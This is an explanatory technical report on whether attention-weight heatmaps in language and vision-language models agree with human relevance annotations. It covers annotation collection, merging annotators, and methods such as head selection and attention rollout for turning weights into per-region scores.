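# Attention weights as explanations: measuring their agreement with human relevance annotations, and what the agreement shows

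## Attention weights, and two ways to judge them as explanations

Attention weights are numbers that a language model computes as it processes its input. Each weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one position in the input contributes when the model updates another. Because each weight belongs to a particular word or image patch, it is easy to color the input by weight and present the result, called a heatmap or attention map, as an explanation of the model's answer. For example, if a model answers "two" when asked how many dogs are in a photo, and the bright patches lie on two dogs, the map seems to explain the answer.

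There are two ways to judge a heatmap of attention weights as an explanation. One is to check whether its bright parts match what a person would mark as relevant, by having people mark the inputs and comparing their marks with the heatmap. The other is to check whether the model's answer depends on those parts, which requires experiments on the model. A good result on one check doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

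### Tokens and patches

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4, a current family of openly released models, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The model converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer revises every vector, and attention is the step that moves information between positions in the sequence. In "the soup was cold", attention can move information from "soup" into the vector at "cold", so that this vector includes what is cold. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token, adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process.

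In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed that the same mechanism works on images. They cut an image into square patches and treated each patch like a word. An image of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels on a side, yields N = HW/P² patches, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196 patches.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, usually processes image patches with a separate vision encoder. A small connecting module then converts the encoder's output into visual tokens, which join the text tokens in the model's input sequence. Each visual token often combines several patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 divides an 896-by-896 image into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, and averaging reduces this to a 16-by-16 grid of 256 visual tokens.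 The models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compress each two-by-two block of visual features into one token.

The token grid limits how fine a map can be. Each Gemma 3 token stands for a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a scratch ten pixels wide shares its token with everything else in that square, and no later processing of the weights can separate them. Grids vary a lot between models. Gemma 4 caps an image at between 70 and 1,120 tokens, depending on the setting, and its 12-billion-parameter version drops the encoder and takes in 48-by-48-pixel patches almost raw. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a 4K photograph that reaches the model as about 8,100 visual tokens. Gemma 4 also divides sound into chunks of 40 milliseconds. In this report, a "region" is any part of the input that someone could mark as relevant, whether a word, a span of text, an image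 patch or a stretch of audio.

### How a model computes one weight

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design that these models build on. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which are separate attention computations running side by side. Within a head, learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

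$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where d_k is the length of a query or key vector.

Suppose again that the sentence is "the soup was cold", and that a head is updating the last word. The head multiplies the query of "cold" with each of the four keys, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A large total means that the query and key point in similar directions. In this example, the invented totals are 0 for "the", 16 for "soup", 4 for "was" and 8 for "cold" itself. The head then divides each total by √d_k. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of length 64, so the divisor is 8 and the scores become 0, 2, 0.5 and 1. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 1, 7.39, 1.65 and 2.72, and divides each result by their sum, 12.76. The resulting weights are 0.08, 0.58, 0.13 and 0.21. The head adds up the four value vectors in those proportions,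 and the result goes into the new vector for "cold".

The 0.58 means that, in this head of this layer, 58 percent of the mixture that updates "cold" comes from the value vector at "soup". It does not mean that "soup" supplies 58 percent of the reason for what the model writes next, because that value vector may contain little useful information, and later layers may not use what it added.

The scaling changes the weights drastically. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so longer vectors produce more extreme scores. Without the division by 8, "soup" would get more than 0.999 of the weight in the example. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this extreme make the gradients too small to learn from.

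Each row of weights sums to one because softmax divides every term by their total. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that this holds even when nothing in the input is relevant. Much of the surplus weight can go to attention sinks, positions that draw a lot of attention whatever the question but carry little content. Some newer models loosen the rule. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has an extra learned term in the denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. (Adding 1 to the denominator in the soup example would bring the sum down to 0.93.) Under the ordinary rule, a bright patch shows only that a weight is high relative to the others in its row.

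### From a row to a heatmap

Repeating the calculation for every word gives a grid, with one row for each word that the head updates:

| Updating | the | soup | was | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | | | |
| soup | 0.35 | 0.65 | | |
| was | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.25 | |
| cold | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The blank cells are zeros. A model that generates text prevents each token from drawing on later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

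A heatmap colors each word by its weight in the bottom row, so "soup" is colored strongly, "cold" faintly, and the other two hardly at all. For a question about an image, the heatmap uses only the entries for visual tokens, taken from the row for the position from which the model produces its answer. These entries are laid out on the tokens' original grid, which is then stretched over the picture.

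That still leaves the choice of head and layer. Qwen3.5-4B, the model that Wang and colleagues study, has eight layers with ordinary attention and 16 heads in each. For one answer position and 8,100 visual tokens, that comes to more than a million weights. The model's remaining layers use a recurrence called Gated DeltaNet, which has no attention weights, as *TokenGate* (2026) notes, so an attention map of this model leaves out whatever passes through those layers. Most Gemma 4 models use attention in every layer, but five of every six layers limit it to a sliding window of the sequence. Any single map therefore summarizes only part of the computation, using a method that someone had to choose.

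### Why people take the map for an explanation

Attention weights have been read as explanations since they were introduced. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added attention to a kind of translation model that previously had to encode the whole source sentence in one vector. They printed the weights as a grid of gray squares, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and took the bright squares to show which English words mattered more for each French word. Their best example was "European Economic Area", a phrase whose word order is reversed in French. The bright squares matched "zone" with "Area", then the next two French words with "Economic" and "European".

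A year later Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, did the same for image captions. Their model computed weights over a 14-by-14 grid for each word of the caption. They enlarged the grid sixteenfold, blurred it and laid it over the photo, which is still roughly how people make these maps. They reported that the maps matched human intuition very strongly and could give a sense of why the model had made a mistake.

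Both papers judged by eye whether the weights matched intuition. More careful comparisons also appeared early. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) printed attention weights next to reference word alignments, and *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) scored the overlap between attention and the output of a conventional alignment program. It also warned that attention may produce alignments that match neither the program's output nor intuition. In the same year, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a side benefit of their design, attention "could yield more interpretable models".

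In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) say one reason attention weights appeal as explanations is that they link the input to the rest of the network and training tunes them for the task. Convenience probably matters too, since a single run of the model produces the weights. By comparison, hiding the cells of an eight-by-eight grid one at a time takes 65 runs, according to *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a competing kind of map.

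Demand for explanations has grown with vision-language models, because a fluent answer doesn't show what it was based on. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that give confident answers with only weak grounding in the image. A radiologist reading a generated report, or an auditor checking a claim, wants to know which part of the image it is based on, and *AnswerMap* calls attention weights the most common lens for this. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) describe a typical case in which a model reports cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on a chest X-ray, and someone who asks what in the image led to that finding gets a heatmap with its hot spot on the heart. The heatmap feels reassuring, but they object that this reassurance is not evidence.

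The objection rests on two technical points. A weight records how much one position drew on another, but, as *AnswerMap* argues, nothing ties that number to the final answer. The vector at a position can also contain information from other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, point out that by the time a model applies attention, the vector at "movie" in a film review may be only 80 percent "movie", with the other 20 percent from "the" and "good". A heatmap would still color only "movie". Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how much these facts undermine attention as an explanation.

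### Agreement, reliance and faithfulness

Much of that argument made little progress because people meant different things by a good explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of these meanings: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

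Suppose a man turns down a dinner invitation and says it's because he has an early train. He does have one, but he dislikes the host and would have stayed home anyway. His explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Asking the other guests whether an early train is a good reason to skip dinner wouldn't reveal this, but cancelling the train would, because he would still stay home. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a system whose explanation for a rain forecast is that the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would find that plausible, but if the system really worked that way, the explanation would be faithful, and the system's designers would badly need to know it.

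Agreement measures the plausibility of an attention map. It is how well the map matches relevance annotations, in which people have marked the regions that matter for a given question about a given input. Reliance is a property of the model and does not depend on any map. An answer relies on a region if changing or removing the region changes the answer. Wang and colleagues measured reliance by masking the part of each image that held the evidence. This lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 22.1 points more than masking an equal area elsewhere. A map is faithful to the extent that its high scores fall on the regions the answer relies on.

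Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgment should have no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the map. Human annotations have a similar problem, because they record what the model should have used. This is clearest when the model is wrong, as when it calls a traffic light green because of the trees behind it. A faithful map highlights the trees, but the annotators marked the light, so the map scores badly on agreement even though it correctly shows what the model used.

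Evidence that people work better with the maps doesn't show that the maps are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

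Faithfulness is also hard to establish. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, so they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks, instead of simply whether it is faithful. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next. A heatmap can still fail these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others, which researchers can test by erasing the highest-scoring parts and seeing whether the prediction changes.

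Sadanandan and Behzadan run the two kinds of check separately on chest X-rays, comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings and also covering patches one at a time to see how the answer changes. A full check of a map starts with agreement. People mark the regions that matter, and the researcher reduces the model's many weights to one score per region. The AUROC then measures agreement as the chance that a relevant region scores higher than an irrelevant one. It means little without the score of a map that ignores the image and the score that people reach against each other, and it can differ a good deal between types of question, such as counting and color questions. The next step is to check whether the answer relies on the regions the map highlights. This involves considering how a map can match the markings while the answer depends on something else, then removing regions and recording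 what happens. A model that inspects products for defects is a good case for trying all these steps before judging what agreement with human annotations shows.

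## Collecting human judgments of relevance

Researchers have collected relevance annotations in several ways, and each records something slightly different.

| Annotation | What people do | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | Mark the words that support an answer | What a reader considers evidence |
| Boxes | Draw a rectangle around the evidence for a question | Roughly where the evidence is, plus whatever else falls inside the rectangle |
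| Deblurring | Sharpen parts of a blurred image with the mouse | What people chose to see more clearly |
| Eye fixations | Read or look while a camera follows their eyes | Where they looked and for how long, whether or not it helped |
| Object or defect masks | Trace the outline of an object or flaw | Which pixels belong to it, often with no question in mind |

Masks are the most precise of these. A box around a diagonal scratch contains mostly undamaged surface, while a mask contains only the scratch. But if annotators draw a mask without knowing the question, it can miss evidence. An outline of a car is enough for a question about its color, but a question about whether the car is parked legally also requires the street sign.

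Eye fixations differ from the other measures of relevance because people also look at words that turn out not to matter. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used webcams to record people searching short texts for the answer to a question. They tested whether the time people spent on each word could identify the words of the correct answer. The average AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Webcams are imprecise, but excluding the worst recordings and those where people answered wrongly barely raised the scores. Reading time also reflects difficulty, since people who spent longer on a text were more likely to get the answer wrong.

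Laboratory eye trackers are more accurate but expensive, so samples are small. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of 12 readers and averaged the total time they spent on each word. This gives every word a graded score, but an AUROC requires each word to be either relevant or irrelevant, so someone has to pick a cutoff.

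### Deblurring images

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, used deblurring to collect annotations on a large scale. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, a blurred image and a question about it. Workers rubbed the image with the mouse to sharpen the parts that would help them answer. Rubbing the same spot again sharpened it further, so the resulting relevance maps are also graded.

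They tried three versions of the task:

- **Blurred image without the answer.** Workers sharpened the image and typed in an answer.
- **Blurred image with the answer.** Workers sharpened as little as possible, while leaving enough for someone else to answer the question.
- **Blurred and original images with the answer.** The task was the same, but workers could also see the sharp original.

To compare the versions, Das and colleagues gave the partly sharpened images to a second group of people and asked them the same questions. This group scored 75.2 percent on images from workers who hadn't seen the answer, 78.7 percent on images from workers who had, and 71.2 percent on images from workers who had also seen the original image. People who saw the original images scored 80.0 percent.

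Workers who didn't know the answer often stopped too early, especially on counting and yes/no questions. Asked how many players are visible in a photo of three, a worker might sharpen an area with two players, type "2" and never find the third, leaving that player out of the map. Workers who knew that the answer was three kept looking. More surprisingly, seeing the original image made the maps worse. Das and colleagues found this version of the task counterintuitive, since workers who could see the picture had to imagine someone trying to answer without it.

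The 78.7 percent suggests that these maps contain nearly everything a person needs. However, Das and colleagues don't report how well people did on the blurred images with nothing sharpened. Some questions are easy to guess or to answer from a blurred image, so part of that score may not be due to the maps. Das and colleagues judged the version with the answer to be the best of the three, and went on to build the VQA-HAT (visual question answering, human attention) dataset. It covers 58,475 training and 1,374 validation pairs of questions and images, from about 800 workers.

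### Highlighting words

Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues built a similar dataset for text, YELP-HAT, from Yelp restaurant reviews (*Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, 2020). Mechanical Turk workers labeled each review positive, negative or neither, and highlighted the words that indicated the label.

Workers earn more by finishing faster, so Sen and colleagues first checked that the workers weren't highlighting words at random. On average, workers took 70 seconds and marked 13 words on 100-word reviews, compared with 44 seconds and 9 words on 50-word reviews. The researchers took this as a sign of informed choices. This is weak evidence, because someone marking words at random might also mark more in a longer text, but the researchers also looked through the maps and found the selections meaningful.

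Sen and colleagues then ran a pilot with eight people to choose between two versions of the task. In one, people read the whole review, decided on its sentiment, and reread it to highlight words. In the other, they could highlight as they read. Everyone tried both, and half started with each. Agreement between participants was 73 percent when they read first and 69 percent when they highlighted while reading. A four-point gap among eight people is weak evidence, and the participants were evenly split on which version they preferred. But when people read first, their highlights were also slightly closer to a reference the researchers had prepared, and fewer highlights contradicted the chosen sentiment. The researchers therefore used the read-first version for the main study, in which three people annotated each of 5,000 reviews.

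In both datasets, people knew or had settled on the answer before they finished marking the evidence. This makes the maps more complete and less noisy, but it also means they show how people would justify an answer, which may not be how they found it.

Annotators still disagreed a good deal. Some marked single words while others marked whole sentences, and some read "I come here often" as praise while others thought it was neutral. One lukewarm review received all three labels. The annotator who called it positive had marked "go for it", and the one who called it negative had marked "otherwise look elsewhere".

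### Merging annotators

When several people annotate the same input, the researcher has to combine their marks. The intersection keeps what everyone marked, the union keeps what at least one person marked, and a majority vote keeps what more than half of them marked.

| Word | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Intersection | Vote | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | | | | | | |
| soup | | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
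| was | | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| cold | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| and | | | | | | |
| the | | | | | | |
| waiter | | | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| ignored | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| us | | | ✓ | | | ✓ |

The intersection has one relevant word, the vote has two and the union has six. Ben stopped after the first complaint, so "ignored" is irrelevant under the intersection, and an attention map that highlights it loses points. Ben also marked a whole phrase, so "was" is relevant under the union, and a map that leaves it out loses points.

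Real annotations diverge just as much. In the 50-word reviews in YELP-HAT, each person marked 10 to 12 words on average, but the intersection of their marks contained only 5 words and the union contained 22. Choosing the intersection or the union can change the result considerably. Attention from the same model scored 0.79 against the intersections and 0.64 against the unions.

None of the three rules is always right. The intersection lets one hasty annotator remove real evidence, and it can be empty, as it would be for the lukewarm review if the annotators had nothing else in common. The union lets one careless annotator add anything. A vote is a reasonable compromise with three or more annotators, but with two it is the same as the intersection. Another option is to count the intersection as relevant and everything outside the union as irrelevant, and leave the disputed words out of the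 score. That would drop 17 of the 50 words in a typical short YELP-HAT review, which is a lot, but all the annotators would agree on the remaining labels.

Annotators can also disagree without being wrong, because there are often several valid ways to justify an answer, as Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) point out in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations. With only one annotation per input, a map that matches a different valid justification is penalized unfairly, so they recommend collecting several annotations. It also makes sense to score maps under more than one rule for merging annotations, and to distrust any ranking of maps that depends on the rule.

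### Enough evidence, or all of it

Instructions can ask annotators for enough evidence to support the answer, or for all the evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to waste any more words on it. The insult alone is enough to show that the review is negative, but a complete annotation would also include the refusal.

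Annotators mark much more text when they are asked to mark all the evidence. In *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets with human highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) had new annotators do this for some of the texts. The marked share rose from between 7 and 9 percent of the text to 19 percent in movie reviews, and from about 1.4 to 4.5 percent in medical articles about clinical trials. The medical professionals who marked the trial articles needed 31 minutes for each one, at an average cost of $13.

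For AUROC, it is usually worth the extra work to have annotators mark every relevant word, because the calculation treats unmarked words as irrelevant. If "great" appears twice in a review and the annotator marks it only once, an attention map that highlights the other "great" scores lower, even though that word is also relevant.

The wording of the instructions also affects the annotations. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave workers the same 100 movie-review snippets with different instructions. Workers marked 21 percent of the words when told to mark those whose removal would make them less confident in the answer, and 45 percent when the examples showed whole phrases. They also agreed with each other most under the first of these instructions, probably because it gave them a concrete test to apply, whereas most of the others told them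 to mark words that "support" the answer or are "critical" for predicting it.

These differences affect the scores of explanation methods. Agreement between Integrated Gradients and the human marks ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 depending on the instruction, as measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Scores for two related methods barely changed, so a comparison between methods can depend on the wording of the instruction.

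Annotators' aims are hard to work out afterwards. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that researchers have described the highlights in FEVER, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, both as complete and as incomplete. They recommend publishing the annotation instructions word for word. Some annotators ignore instructions, however. In a commonsense question task, Chiang and Lee found that 17 percent of annotations from a loosely screened group marked nothing at all, even though the instructions said that empty submissions would be rejected. Stricter screening reduced this to 1.7 percent, but some workers still marked only the first word or seemingly random words.

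### Questions with nothing to mark

Some answers aren't based on any particular region of an image. If someone asks whether there is a dog in a photo and there isn't, the evidence is the absence of a dog everywhere, so an annotator could mark the whole image or none of it. Either way, the AUROC is undefined, because computing it requires at least one relevant and one irrelevant region. The same problem occurs when the answer is that a product has no defects.

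Text datasets differ in how they handle examples where no particular words support the label. In WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments with personal attacks highlighted, a comment without an attack should have no highlights. In e-SNLI, people judge whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and highlight words to show why. When the answer was "neither", they could highlight only the second sentence. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that no highlight really justifies that answer, so an attention map that disagrees with the highlights may not be wrong. DeYoung and colleagues deleted all the claims labeled "not enough info" from their version of FEVER.

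Researchers can reasonably delete questions without local evidence if they report how many they deleted. The resulting score then does not measure how the attention maps behave on those questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest checking whether highlighting can justify an answer at all, which is best done before paying annotators.

### Boxes from existing data

Many recent image datasets avoid most of this labor by reusing older annotations. Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Visual CoT*, assembled 438,000 question-answer pairs, each with a box around the region that is supposed to be essential for the answer. They took images and annotations from 12 earlier datasets and produced the boxes in different ways:

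- For documents, infographics and photos containing text, text-recognition software found the words that matched the answer, and those words became the box.
- For one large set of captioned photos, GPT-4 wrote questions about small objects, and the boxes came from people who had already outlined the objects mentioned in the captions.
- For questions about how objects relate to each other, they reused existing boxes around the relevant objects.

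The boxes cover about 13 percent of the image on average. They were made mainly for training and are useful for that, but they are a weaker standard for judging attention maps, because for much of the data nobody looked at the question and marked what mattered. Matching text to the answer finds where the answer is printed, but not what identifies it as the answer. If a question asks for the total on an invoice, for instance, the box may contain the number without the word "total" beside it.

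Questions about relations have a similar gap. For a question about the material of the desk to the left of a woman, Shao and colleagues box the desk. A person would also need to find the woman to identify the desk, but a map that highlights her would lose points. *Watch Wider and Think Deeper* (2026) presents CoCoT-70K, a newer dataset that also builds on existing question-answer pairs but allows several boxes per question, which can at least include both the desk and the woman. It also contains descriptions of the regions and written reasoning. Anyone using such a dataset to measure agreement should still have people check a sample of the boxes against the questions.

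### Human annotations as a gold standard

Researchers often treat human highlights, also called rationales, as the correct answer that an attention map should reproduce. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested these highlights on six text datasets with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to the transformer RoBERTa. They gave each model only the highlighted words to see whether its prediction stayed the same, and then only the other words to see whether its confidence fell.

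The human rationales often did badly. In five of the six datasets, the marked words preserved RoBERTa's predictions less well than they preserved those of logistic regression or random forests, although RoBERTa was the most accurate model. Removing the marked words also affected RoBERTa less than expected if they contained all the evidence.

Some of these failures were the annotators' fault. One annotator, checking a claim about an album's release year, did not mark the album's title. With only the marked words as input, the model's probability for its original answer fell by 0.995. Another annotator marked one insult in an abusive comment but missed a second, so deleting the marked insult changed the model's probability by only 0.001.

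In other cases the model failed even though the annotation was adequate. One text described a man sitting on a couch, and the claim was that he was lying down. The marked words should have been enough to show a contradiction, but the model did not predict one from them. The test can also mislead. When a comment contained no attack, annotators had nothing to mark, and the model predicted "no attack" from the empty input. The empty annotation therefore appeared almost perfectly sufficient despite containing no information.

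Even so, RoBERTa was more accurate on the marked words alone than on the full text in four of the six datasets, under at least one of two training setups. Human rationales can therefore be good evidence for the right answer even when they poorly describe what a model needs to repeat its own prediction.

Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard". These rationales are still the natural reference for measuring agreement, but mistakes like the missing album title limit how well even an excellent map can score. One way to catch such mistakes is to have new people try to answer from the marked regions alone, as Das and colleagues did with their deblurred images. If they can't, the annotation is probably missing something, since the check involves no model whose quirks could explain the failure.

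## Turning attention weights into one score per region

An annotation is a single map, but a model produces thousands of rows of attention weights for every answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly released vision-language model that researchers often use for this work, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 rows for every position in the sequence and 10,240 for a ten-token answer. Before comparing the model with the annotation, a researcher has to reduce these rows to one score per region. Several reasonable methods of doing this can give quite different maps.

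### Which position to read from

The first choice is the reading position, the position whose attention rows go into the map. It can be a word in the question, the last token of the prompt, or one or more tokens of the answer.

Using the rows of question words is risky because they can't draw on later tokens. In "What color is the car next to the bus?", the row at "car" can show where the cars are but not which one the question means, because the model computes that row without access to "bus". If the prompt puts the question before the image, the question's rows contain no image weights.

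Taking attention from the end of the prompt avoids both problems, since the model has the whole image and question by then. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of the text for this reason. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) uses the token that marks the start of the answer. These positions often differ because chat models insert formatting tokens between the question and the answer.

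The model predicts an answer such as "two" from the position before it, so using the attention row at "two" is an easy off-by-one error. That row helps predict the next token, which may only be a full stop. For longer answers, *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) adds up the weights over all the generated tokens, while *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) makes a separate map for each token. Separate maps are more informative for an answer like "The car is red", where only one or two words need evidence from the image, but researchers must then choose which word's map to compare with the annotation.

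The prompt also affects the score. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,450 questions from TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photos, each annotated with a box around the relevant text. It divided the average attention weight on tokens inside the box by the average over the whole image. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered both this ratio and accuracy, while prompts that guided them to the relevant region raised both. So if people use a model with step-by-step reasoning, a map made with a short direct-answer prompt may overstate how well the model's attention matches the relevant region.

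### Layers and heads

Early layers are usually a poor choice. Park and colleagues compared the attention weight per patch inside and outside the evidence boxes of the Visual CoT dataset, for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In both models, attention in layers 0 to 10 distinguished the evidence poorly, and attention in the middle and later layers did so more reliably. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) reports that *Gaze Heads* (2026) found the closest match between attention and the region being described in layers 20 to 28 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers.

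Heads within a layer also differ a lot. When Kang and colleagues averaged the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the map was sparse and noisy, but a few heads consistently highlighted the object the text described. They call these localization heads, and found them without annotations. They ran the model on 1,000 examples from RefCOCO, a dataset of photos with phrases that each refer to one object, and kept the heads that put enough of their total attention weight on the image (at least 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B). For each example, they picked the ten of these heads with the lowest spatial entropy, then ranked heads by how often they were picked.

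Spatial entropy measures how scattered a map is. Kang and colleagues mark every token whose weight is above the map's average, group marked tokens that touch, and compute

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where p_i is the share of the marked tokens in group i. A map with one group has an entropy of 0, while a map with four equal groups has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39.

The ranking predicted how well a head's map overlapped the true outline of the object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model tested. Adding up the maps of three heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B and drawing a box around the result scored 86.5 on RefCOCO's validation images. Shikra-7B, a model trained to output boxes, scored 87.0, and the best earlier training-free method scored 65.0.

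Peng and colleagues found that heads with both low entropy and high attention to the image favored the annotated regions more than heads chosen only for their attention to the image. Low entropy alone isn't enough, since a head that puts all its weight on one meaningless patch also produces a single group.

Heads that locate evidence on one task often do so on another. *Gaze Heads* ranked heads by where their attention fell while a model described comic strips. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) then searched for such heads on a different task and found 32, of which 23 were in the top 100 of the earlier ranking, compared with about three expected by chance. But the second task also depended on heads with other functions. The top 100 included few of these, and none of the 16 that handled language. A map built from a few good locating heads can therefore match the annotation well while leaving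 out most of what the model does with the image.

### Averages, maxima and rollout

Once the researcher has chosen some heads, the simplest way to combine them is to average their weights. Another option is to take the highest weight that any head gives each region. In this invented example, the evidence is in patch C, and two of the three heads put most of their weight on an irrelevant patch, A:

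| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The average ranks C second, and the maximum ties it with A. The maximum is better at preserving the signal from a single good head, but it also preserves the patch that each bad head weights most, which is a serious drawback with a thousand heads.

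The scores also depend on whether the researcher rescales each head before averaging. In a plain average, a head that puts 90 percent of its weight on the image counts 18 times as much as one that puts 5 percent there. Rescaling each head's image weights to sum to one makes the heads count equally, but it amplifies heads that hardly use the image.

Averages and maxima both ignore the mixing of information between positions in earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the heads in each layer to get one matrix W, and combine it with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

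$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Rollout includes the identity matrix because a transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector already at that position. Rollout treats each as half of the result. Multiplying the matrices then adds up the weights of every path from an input token to the reading position.

The earlier grid of weights for "the soup was cold" can serve as the first layer. In a hypothetical second layer, "cold" gives 0.60 of its weight to "was" and only 0.10 to "soup".

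| For "cold" | the | soup | was | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer weights | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After adding the identity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rollout over both layers | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

"Soup" now scores higher than "was". "Soup" reaches "cold" by three paths. The direct path in the second layer contributes 0.05 × 0.825, or 0.04. The path through "was", which took in some of "soup" in the first layer, contributes 0.30 × 0.315, or 0.09. The largest contribution, 0.60 × 0.29, or 0.17, comes from what "cold" had already taken from "soup" in the first layer. A map of the second layer alone would miss the last two paths, which make up most of the score.

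Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the model's probability for the correct answer changed. In the last layer, rollout scores correlated with these changes at 0.71, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. However, raw attention from the first layer reached 0.69, so it gave most of the benefit without rollout. They also compared the scores with gradients on a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, and the correlation was very low for both rollout (0.13) and raw attention (0.09).

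These tests measure the model's reliance on regions rather than agreement with human annotations. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes that the original evaluation included no relevance labels made independently of the model.

Rollout also favors the first token in models that generate text, because that token can only attend to itself and any weight that reaches it stays there. In the soup example, stacking 32 copies of the first layer would give "the" more than 99 percent of the rollout score for "cold". Abnar and Zuidema, whose models had no such restriction, warn about this and recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

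A more general difficulty is that the rows of a rollout matrix can become nearly identical. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It ranges from 1, when two rows don't overlap, to 0, when every row is the same. They prove that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row. In their experiments with models that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, rows became more alike with depth. If that happens in a vision-language model, the map will be almost the same whichever position the researcher reads from.

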